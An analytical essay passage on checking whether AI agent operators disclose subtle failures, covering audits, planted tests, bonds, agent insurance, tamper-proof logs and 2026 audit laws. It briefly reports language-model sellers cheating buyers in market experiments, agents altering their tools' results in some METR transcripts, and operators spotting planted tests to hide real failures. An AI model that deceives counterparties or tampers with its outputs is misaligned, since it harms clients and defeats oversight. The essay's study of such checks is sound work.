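Dulleck and colleagues contrast their results with earlier experiments by Huck, Lünser and Tyran on goods whose quality buyers can judge after purchase. In those markets, reputation made trade more efficient, and competition made it more efficient still. The threat of losing customers seems to work much better when customers can judge what they bought.

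### Language models as sellers and buyers

*From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (Erlei, 2025) tested the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the same kind of market. When both buyers and sellers were copies of the model, every buyer traded under liability and none traded without it. Sellers told to maximise their own payoff cheated whenever they could, and sellers with no stated goal often did too. Each market lasted only one round, so reputation played no part.

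In another version, people could let the model sell for them and choose its goal. Without liability or verifiability, when the goals were hidden, 53% of buyers chose a self-interested model, probably because it charged less, and 20% chose one that tried to maximise the combined payoff of buyer and seller. When buyers could see the goals, these shares changed to 11% and 58%. Competition can reward honesty if buyers have reliable information about it. Here the experimenter guaranteed that the stated goals were real. An operator could show the shop its agent's instructions, but the shop couldn't tell from them whether the operator's engineers look for overpayments or report them.

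*LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (Erlei and Meub, 2026) extended the game to 16 rounds with a newer model, GPT-5.1, and tested it with and without reputation. Without verifiability, self-interested sellers undertreated nearly every buyer with a big problem, even when buyers could recognise the sellers. Buyers kept returning once prices were low enough. With these sellers, the four buyers together earned $55 over the 16 rounds with reputation and $160 without it; they would have earned $102 by staying out of the market. Reputation helped buyers when the sellers had no stated goal, raising buyers' earnings from $103 to $184, but those sellers still undertreated about 87% of the time.

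These are simulations with one model and short instructions, so they are weak evidence of how a company would run its agent. They are more relevant to shops that let AI choose their suppliers. Erlei and Meub's buyers had a record of their own bad outcomes and still focused mostly on price. If AI buyers in real markets do the same, operators would have less to fear from a poor reputation.

### How competition can punish candour

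Suppose the shop compares the operator that hides its subtle failures with a competitor whose agent is equally good but who reports every failure. From what the shop knows, the candid operator's agent succeeds 95% of the time and the silent operator's 96.9%. The shop therefore has reason to prefer the silent operator, unless it distrusts silence enough for unraveling to work.

Chiu, Zhang and van der Schaar (2026), in *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs*, simulate a marketplace where AI workers bid for jobs and each finished job updates a public rating. Their basic rule ranks bids, apart from some random variation, by

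rating^0.6 / price^0.4.

If the two operators' ratings matched their known success rates, the candid one would have to charge about 97 cents per request to compete with a silent rival charging $1. On 10,000 requests a month, it would take in about $290 less, in addition to what it spends on refunds and repairs.

Price competition did some harm in the simulation even though the platform scored every job. When workers could see earlier winning prices, they undercut each other and spent less time training. They trained more when their pay depended on the quality of their work. Real operators may have a further reason to neglect quality, because their ratings don't reflect some of their mistakes.

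A client can make candour an advantage by judging failures according to who found them. It could treat a subtle failure that the operator reports as evidence that the operator checks for such failures, and hold a failure against the operator if an outsider finds it. For this to encourage reporting, the operator must believe in advance that the client will judge failures this way.

### When reputation works

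Reputation disciplines an operator best when failures come to light while it still wants the client's business. If an omission by an AI agent handling insurance surfaces after three years, the operator may already have lost the contract for other reasons or closed. Clients also have to be able to trace the failure to the operator. If a shop's staff and its AI agent both issue refunds, an overpayment in the accounts doesn't show which of them made it.

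Sharing information among clients can matter even more. Suppose the operator has 50 clients like the shop, hides subtle failures from all of them, and each client has a 0.2% chance per month of finding proof. If a client that finds proof leaves quietly, the operator's expected loss is 0.002 × $40,000 = $80 per client, far less than the $2,000 it saves. If that client tells the others and they all leave, the operator has about a 9.5% chance each month of losing $2 million. Its expected loss is then about $190,000, more than the $100,000 it saves, so a selfish operator would report the failures.

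But clients may not want to share what they find. A shop that warns its competitors about a bad supplier saves them money and has to admit that it overpaid. Huck, Lünser and Tyran found no difference between buyers who knew a seller's full record and buyers who knew only their own experience, but those buyers could see the quality of each purchase. Sharing should help more when each client sees only a few of the failures.

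Staying silent about subtle failures helps an operator's reputation when clients rarely find those failures themselves, can't tell concealment from ignorance, and choose the supplier with the fewest known mistakes. The operator of the refund agent could then improve its reputation by switching off the program that finds overpayments.

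## Checks that do not depend on the operator's candour

The shop doesn't have to wait for the operator to report overpayments. It can hire an auditor, plant test cases, hold back money, or compare the payments with its own policy. These measures work reasonably well on failures that somebody would have noticed anyway. Whether they work on subtle failures depends mostly on whether anyone outside the operator can recognise one when looking directly at it.

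### Random audits

Suppose the shop pays an auditor to examine refunds chosen at random. If nobody else is likely to find a subtle failure, the discovery probability is

*q* = audit rate × recognition rate,

where the recognition rate is the chance that an auditor who examines a failure sees that it is one. With a discovery penalty of $40 and a reporting cost of $10, the operator reports only if *q* is above 0.25. An auditor who recognises half the failures therefore has to examine half the refunds. (The 5% chance of discovery by other people would reduce this to about 42%.) An auditor who recognises only a tenth of them can't raise *q* above 0.1 even by examining every refund, so the operator stays silent unless the penalty reaches $100.

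At $3 a check, examining half the refunds costs $15,000 a month. The overpayments cost only $4,000, so the shop would be better off accepting them. The $900 sample of 300 refunds described earlier would let the shop roughly estimate the number of subtle failures, but *q* would be only 0.03, so the operator would have almost no reason to report them.

The shop can make a small sample more effective by charging for all the failures it represents. Each of the 300 sampled refunds stands for about 33 refunds, so the shop could claim about $667, instead of $20, for each unreported failure in the sample. On average, the operator would then pay the full $20 for every failure it didn't report, which is more than the $10 a report costs. The monthly bill would vary by chance, mostly between $1,300 and $7,300. But on average it would equal the shop's real loss, so a court would probably accept it more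 readily than a penalty of ten times the loss.

This makes up for a low audit rate but not for a low recognition rate. If the auditor recognises only a tenth of the failures, the operator pays $2 on average for each failure it hides, so hiding failures is again cheaper than reporting them.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

An auditor can also recognise a problem and leave it out of the report. The best evidence on this comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants with high pollution potential have had to submit yearly audits since 1996. Under the rules described in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), audit teams needed a new certificate every two years, no firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and auditors could lose their certification for inaccurate reports.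 But each plant chose and paid its own auditor, usually for less than the estimated cost of a proper audit, so auditors probably skipped some measurements.

Duflo and colleagues ran a two-year experiment with the state regulator and all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. According to 3ie, an organisation that helped to fund the study, 233 of them entered a new system with four changes:

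- the experiment assigned each plant an auditor at random
- a central fund paid the auditor a flat fee, high enough to cover the measurements
- a technical agency repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning
- in the second year, auditors' pay depended on how accurate the repeat readings showed them to be

Under the old system, 29% of audit readings falsely showed that a plant met the pollution standard, and many of these readings were just below the limit. The new system cut these false readings by 80%. Auditors who worked under both systems at once reported more truthfully under the new one. Plants in the new system also reduced their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average. The dirtiest plants cut the most, probably because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for them.

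The experiment introduced the four changes together, so it can't show how much each contributed, but Duflo and colleagues have some non-experimental evidence that paying for accuracy itself helped.

This kind of reform is easier for pollution because a second team can measure the same chimney within a couple of weeks and expect a similar answer. A second person can likewise compare a refund with the policy. But two honest lawyers may disagree about whether an agent's legal research missed an important case, so a repeat check can't easily show that the first lawyer was biased. The new system got auditors to report what they measured, without having to help them recognise anything that was hard to spot.

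### The audit measures of 2026

Illinois, California and the White House all took steps towards outside audits of AI companies in 2026, but each left the choice of auditor to the company.

Illinois's SB 315 requires large developers of the most advanced AI models to undergo an independent audit every year from 2028. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, written before the bill became law, explains that the developer hires and pays the auditor. The fee can't depend on the result, and the auditor can have no other financial interest in the developer. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) adds that auditors need demonstrated technical expertise and must also assess the developer's internal controls. According to Wilson Sonsini, auditors can see unredacted versions of published documents. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and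 Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* says the public gets a "high-level summary".

These rules are sensible, but rules were not enough in Gujarat. Illinois bars a developer from paying an auditor more for a good report, but the auditor can still hope to be hired again next year.

California's SB 813 and AB 1405, signed on 9 September, regulate who may carry out AI audits. According to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, auditors will have to register from 2029, can't evaluate their own earlier work, and must keep their reports for ten years. The laws also create a voluntary higher tier of auditors with state credentials. They don't require anyone to have an audit. A company that wants one presumably picks the auditor and pays for it, even though the legislator who wrote AB 1405 told CBS News, "We cannot expect industry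 to simply grade its own homework" (*California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*). An executive order of 18 September brought some of the deadlines forward by about a year and raised the possibility of placing auditors inside the companies that build the most advanced models.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on 29 September. Six AI companies signed it, but it creates no new legal requirement, as Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The companies promise to work with an external auditor or evaluator, whose reports go to an independent committee of the board. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord doesn't provide for a government-appointed auditor or a single method of testing.

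The Illinois law and the accord cover companies that develop the most advanced models, so neither applies to a software company that runs a refund agent on someone else's model. Even a developer that runs its own refund agent probably wouldn't learn much about lamps from the Illinois audit, because it checks compliance with the law's section on safety frameworks, which are developers' published plans for handling catastrophic risks (DLA Piper, 2026). Legislators can also require audits of operators. Another California law, SB 1119, requires independent child-safety audits for operators of companion chatbots, according to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation*.

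### Planted tests

The shop could create failures and see whether the operator reports them, instead of searching for real ones. For example, if the shop knows that the agent overpays for lamps, it could have a mystery shopper claim for a broken one. Duflo and colleagues cite a theoretical argument by Rahman (2012) for contracts of this type, in which an employer secretly changes something at random and checks whether the worker reports the change.

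Suppose the shop plants 60 such errors a month among the operator's 10,000 tasks, which also contain 200 real subtle failures. The planted errors look exactly like the real ones and cost the same $10 to report. When the operator comes across an error, there is a 60 in 260 chance that the shop planted it and will know if the operator says nothing. The expected cost of silence is therefore

(60/260) × $40 + (200/260) × $2 = $10.77.

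That is just above $10, so the operator reports every error it finds, including the real ones. With 50 planted errors, silence costs $9.60 and the operator keeps quiet; it starts reporting at 54 planted errors.

The operator also needs a reason to look for errors. With 60 planted errors, finding and reporting all 260 errors, planted and real, saves it $200 a month, which is about 77 cents an error or 2 cents a task. It would run a cheap program for that but wouldn't pay a person $3 to check each refund. To make human checks worthwhile for the operator, the shop would have to plant well over 1,000 errors a month.

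A larger penalty for missed tests would reduce the number needed. If the operator lost slightly more than $170 for each test it missed, ten tests a month would be enough to make reporting financially worthwhile. The operator would risk only about $1,700 a month, which it can afford. Because the errors in the tests are known, nobody could dispute that it had missed one.

These checks fail if the operator can identify the tests. Mystery shoppers may stand out because they have no purchase history or because they all claim for lamps. The operator could then report the planted errors, hide the real ones and appear candid.

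The shop also can't plant an error it has never thought of. Suppose half of the 200 real failures are of an unfamiliar kind, such as misreading a manufacturer's new warranty. If the operator can tell the two kinds apart, 27 tests are enough to make it report the 100 familiar failures, but staying silent about an unfamiliar one still costs it only $2. In the biology laboratory described earlier, nobody would have planted an analysis that used one fly to represent the group until the scientists had caught an agent doing it. After that, anyone could use the error to test other agents. Planted tests are therefore best at stopping known kinds of failure from going unreported again.

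Looking for familiar failures can uncover unfamiliar ones, especially if a person redoes the whole task. But the operator would prefer a program that looks only for errors the shop is likely to plant.

### Withheld fees and bonds

Several proposals would make operators put money at risk. The client can pay its fee into escrow, where a third party holds the money until the work meets agreed conditions. The operator can also post a bond, a deposit that it loses if it doesn't do what it promised.

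A bond solves the problem of an operator that can't afford its penalties. A $40,000 bond would cover the $200 penalty calculated earlier for each of a month's 200 subtle failures. Tying up the money would cost about $333 a month at 10% annual interest. But a bond doesn't help anyone discover a failure, so a *q* of 0.05 would stay at 0.05.

*Quantifying Trust* (Hua, Peng and colleagues, 2026) combines these tools in its Agentic Risk Standard. The client and the operator sign an agreement that defines success, and the client pays the fee into escrow. When the operator submits the work, an evaluator compares it with the agreement, and the fee goes to the operator or back to the client.

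If the agent also handles the client's money, an insurer can cover possible losses for a premium and require a deposit from the operator. In one example, an agent charges $2 to exchange $10 for Canadian dollars, and the insurer asks for a 20-cent premium and a $1 deposit. If something goes wrong, the client has to file a claim with evidence of the loss.

The evaluator's verdict determines whether the fee is released, whether the deposit is lost and whether a claim is eligible. For the currency exchange, a bank receipt is probably enough to reach a verdict. For the lamp, if the agreement only requires the agent to issue a refund and close the request, the evaluator approves the $80 and the operator gets its fee. If the agreement requires the refund to follow the shop's policy, the evaluator needs the policy and has to apply it correctly. The money then depends on a real check, which someone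 has to design and pay for.

The standard requires the parties to agree on a test of success before the agent starts work. This is better than a contract that treats the shopper's silence as success.

In *Resourced Authority*, Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme (2026) propose letting the people affected by an agent vote with money on whether it may keep running. They accept a similar limit by restricting their scheme, which includes a liability bond, to agents whose results someone can reliably verify.

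### Insurance that pays when a log proves a failure

In *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance*, Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues (2026) tested how often a program can prove that an agent broke a rule. In their scheme, the operator makes specific promises, such as never paying out more than a certain amount, and backs each one with a deposit on a blockchain, a shared record that no single party can quietly change.

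Software then logs each action the agent takes and sends the client a signed digital fingerprint of the log so far. A client that suspects a broken promise files a claim and puts down a deposit of its own, to discourage baseless claims. The operator has three days to give the log to an independent verifier, which runs a program to check it against the promise. The client receives the payout if the log shows a violation, is missing, or doesn't match the fingerprints, so the operator can't save money by deleting evidence.

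The team ran these checks on logs from three sets of tests. AgentDojo contains attacks designed to trick an agent into actions such as sending money to a criminal. τ³-bench is a newer version of the customer-service tests described earlier, and ClawsBench covers office work. The team also tried adding structured records to the last two. In τ³-bench, for instance, agents got a tool that asks for the customer's permission and stores the answer as data, so the program doesn't have to interpret a conversation.

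| | Runs with a violation | Detected from ordinary records | Detected with structured records |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 427 | 399 (93%) | Not retested |
| τ³-bench | 274 | 49 (18%) | 164 (60%) |
| ClawsBench | 8 | 3 | 3 |
| All | 709 | 451 (63.6%) | 566 (79.8%), with AgentDojo unchanged |

The overall rates overstate how well the method works for most purposes. AgentDojo supplies 60% of the violations, and the team could write promises to fit its attacks, such as a ban on messages that contain one particular phishing link. In customer service, which is closer to the refund agent's work, the rate rose from 18% to 60%. The correct answers for τ³-bench and ClawsBench came from a majority vote of three language models, which agreed with human reviewers on 51 of 60 runs.

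These rates assume that somebody has already filed a claim. The client receives only the fingerprints, and the operator keeps the log until there is a dispute. If the shop has a 5% chance of noticing an overpayment and the verifier has a 60% chance of confirming it, the operator pays for only 3% of its subtle failures.

The shop would do much better to have the verifier check every log, whether or not anyone complains. If the τ³-bench rates applied to the refund agent, *q* would be about 0.18 with ordinary records and 0.6 with structured ones. The expected cost of silence would rise from about $7 to $24, so structured records alone would make reporting worthwhile. The checks would need little computing, because the verifier took 0.3 seconds to check a log of 10,000 records.

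False alarms could be the bigger expense. With structured records, the program flagged 7.4% of the runs without a violation. At that rate, it would raise about 700 false alarms among the refund agent's 9,500 correct results, while finding 120 of the 200 subtle failures. The rate may be lower for customer service, where the program flagged only 1 of 53 runs without a violation.

The method works only for rules that a program can check from the log. It could enforce a $60 refund limit, but not a rule that requires someone to judge whether a blurry photo shows a broken lamp. If a program can detect an excessive refund afterwards, the operator can usually run the same program beforehand and block the payment. The insurance may be useful mainly because it gives operators a reason to do this.

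### Whether insurers have reason to look

A traditional insurer loses money on an agent's failures only when someone makes a claim, so it may not share the shop's interest in finding hidden ones. Suppose it covers the shop's overpayments. Outsiders find ten a month, so the insurer pays out $200 a month. If it searched for the rest, it would have to pay $4,000 for that month. Even if the operator then fixed the flaw at once, the insurer would need 19 months to recover the extra $3,800.

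An insurer has a better reason to look for failures before it sells the policy, when it can demand a repair without owing anything for past ones. But the repair would still save the insurer only $200 a month, so it wouldn't spend more than that on the search, even though the shop stands to gain $4,000.

Insurers have more at stake when a hidden failure could later lead to a very large claim, as when an agent leaves a warehouse out of a fire policy. They also face the risk of many clients failing at once. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* reports that over 80% of AI deployments rely on just three model providers, so a single defect could affect many policyholders. An insurer that covers hundreds of operators has reason to investigate that risk, though a single operator has little.

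At present, many insurers don't seem to check very closely. According to the same report, most of the risk from agents falls under existing policies that neither mention it nor charge for it, and some insurers have begun to exclude it. In surveys the report cites, nearly half of underwriters at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, thought their policyholders managed AI risk adequately, but only one in five businesses said they had a mature system for governing autonomous agents. The report recommends that insurers test agents both before and after covering them. Its lead author works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which presumably stands to gain if insurers take this advice, but the recommendation is consistent with the arithmetic above.

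Bauer (2026), in *Insuring the Fallback*, explains in theory why an insurer's money can't replace an insurer's inspection. In his model, a firm that uses AI promises to pay damages for failures, in order to show clients that its staff can still catch the AI's mistakes. The promise is informative because a firm with skilled staff expects to pay less often. The range of contract sizes over which it can distinguish skilled firms from unskilled ones is at most proportional to

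*W* + (1 + *λ*) × *m* × *K*,

where *W* is the firm's own capital, *K* is the insurer's, *λ* is the insurer's mark-up, and *m* is the probability that the insurer's audit reveals how skilled the firm is. With $1 million of its own, $10 million from the insurer and a mark-up of 20%, a firm has $4 million of useful backing if *m* is 0.25. If the insurer doesn't audit, *m* is zero and the useful backing is $1 million, however much money the insurer has.

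The range also shrinks in proportion to the probability that a client can prove a failure, so clients can learn little from the promise about subtle failures. The insurer's audit helps clients tell firms apart, but the insurer earns nothing from that benefit, so it will probably audit less than clients would like. Bauer's paper is purely theoretical, so it can't show how large this shortfall is.

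### Letting the affected party check

The people affected by an agent's work can check it easily if they have the right information. In the tests described earlier, agents rarely claimed success falsely when the customer could see whether the phone worked. An operator or a client can sometimes create the same situation on purpose. For example, when the refund agent refuses a claim, it could state the rule it applied and the delivery date it relied on, so that the shopper can object if the date is wrong. A recruiting agent could similarly send rejected applicants the employment dates it read from their CVs.

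Such messages cost almost nothing and can make a subtle failure visible. In the example, the operator would start to report wrong refusals on its own if at least a quarter of the affected shoppers were likely to complain. But the messages don't help with the lamp, because a shopper who learns that the limit was $60 and that she received $80 has no reason to write back.

The shop loses the money on the lamp, so it has a good reason to pay 1 cent per refund, or $100 a month, for a program that checks every payment against the policy. The shop needs its own record of the payments, a clear limit to compare them with, and someone who wants to know the results, which may rule out a manager whose bonus depends on how many requests the agent closes.

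### Logs that the operator can't edit

All of these checks work better if the operator can't alter or delete the evidence. The shop could keep its own record of every action the agent takes in its systems, or have an outside company store one. Recording the fingerprints for verifiable agent insurance costs less than 1 cent per session.

Independent logs also protect against tampering by the agent. Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues cite METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, in which METR found that agents had altered their tools' results in about 7% of the transcripts it reviewed. A log is much more useful if neither the agent nor the operator can overwrite it.

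Someone still has to read a stored log to find a failure, but a shop that holds the log can search much more easily for similar failures after finding one. If easier access raised the chance that a discovery prompts a full search to 10%, from the earlier 3%, the average *q* would rise from about 0.30 to about 0.65, and the operator could expect to lose $26 by hiding a failure.

This works when one flaw causes many failures. It helps much less with isolated mistakes, or when the log omits the important fact. For example, a log may record that the agent paid $80 but not which version of the policy it read.

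### Employees who speak up

The operator's employees may know about failures that no outside check would find. In the earlier example with five such employees, raising each one's chance of telling an outsider from 2% to 4.6% would bring *q* to 0.25, the point at which the operator reports. Legal protection for employees who speak up could plausibly raise their chances that much, though nobody has measured its effect at AI operators.

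Illinois's new law requires large frontier developers to let employees report concerns anonymously within the company. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says that the developer must update the employee every month and send summaries to its directors every quarter. Employees can also call a hotline run by the state's attorney general. California lets employees covered by its frontier-AI law sue an employer that retaliates against them, according to Wilson Sonsini, while New York's frontier-AI law has no whistleblower provisions. As with the audit rules, these protections cover only people who work at developers of the most advanced models, so an engineer at the refund company would have to rely on general employment law.

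Whistleblowers can reveal why an operator didn't look for failures, which a log can't. If a manager rejects a program that would find overpayments because he doesn't want to tell the shop about them, the engineer who proposed it may be the only witness. But if nobody suggests such a program, a whistleblower has nothing to reveal. A cautious operator may also respond to stronger whistleblower protection by telling fewer employees about its failures.

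### What the checks cost and what they miss

The table compares the checks for the refund agent, using the invented figures from above.

| Check | Main cost | Subtle failures it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Audit of half the refunds | $15,000 a month | Those the auditor can't recognise or prefers not to report |
| Audit of 300 refunds, with damages scaled up | $900 a month | The same |
| Planted tests | Designing at least 54 convincing tests a month | Kinds that nobody has thought of |
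| Escrow or a bond | An evaluator, plus about $333 a month for a $40,000 bond | Those the evaluator approves |
| Program that checks every log | Under $100 a month for recording, plus the time spent on false alarms | Those that require judgement or leave no trace in the log |
| Ordinary insurance | The premium | Those that never lead to a claim |
| The shop's own comparison with its policy | $100 a month | Those that break no clear rule |
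| Explanations to shoppers | Very little | Those in the shopper's favour |
| Independent log | Storage | Those that nobody searches for |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Handling the reports | Those that no employee knows about |

For the lamp, the shop's own comparison is the best choice because it is cheap, finds nearly all the overpayments, and doesn't require the operator's cooperation.

An agent that does legal research is much harder to check, because there is no fixed limit, such as $60, to compare its work with. The client could have a lawyer redo 5% of the research, after planting some known errors in the work she reviews. If she finds half of the planted errors, each real error she finds represents about 40 across all the research, and the client can charge the operator on that basis. The estimate will be too low if real errors are harder to find than planted ones, which seems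 likely when the agent has missed a case that the lawyer hasn't heard of either.
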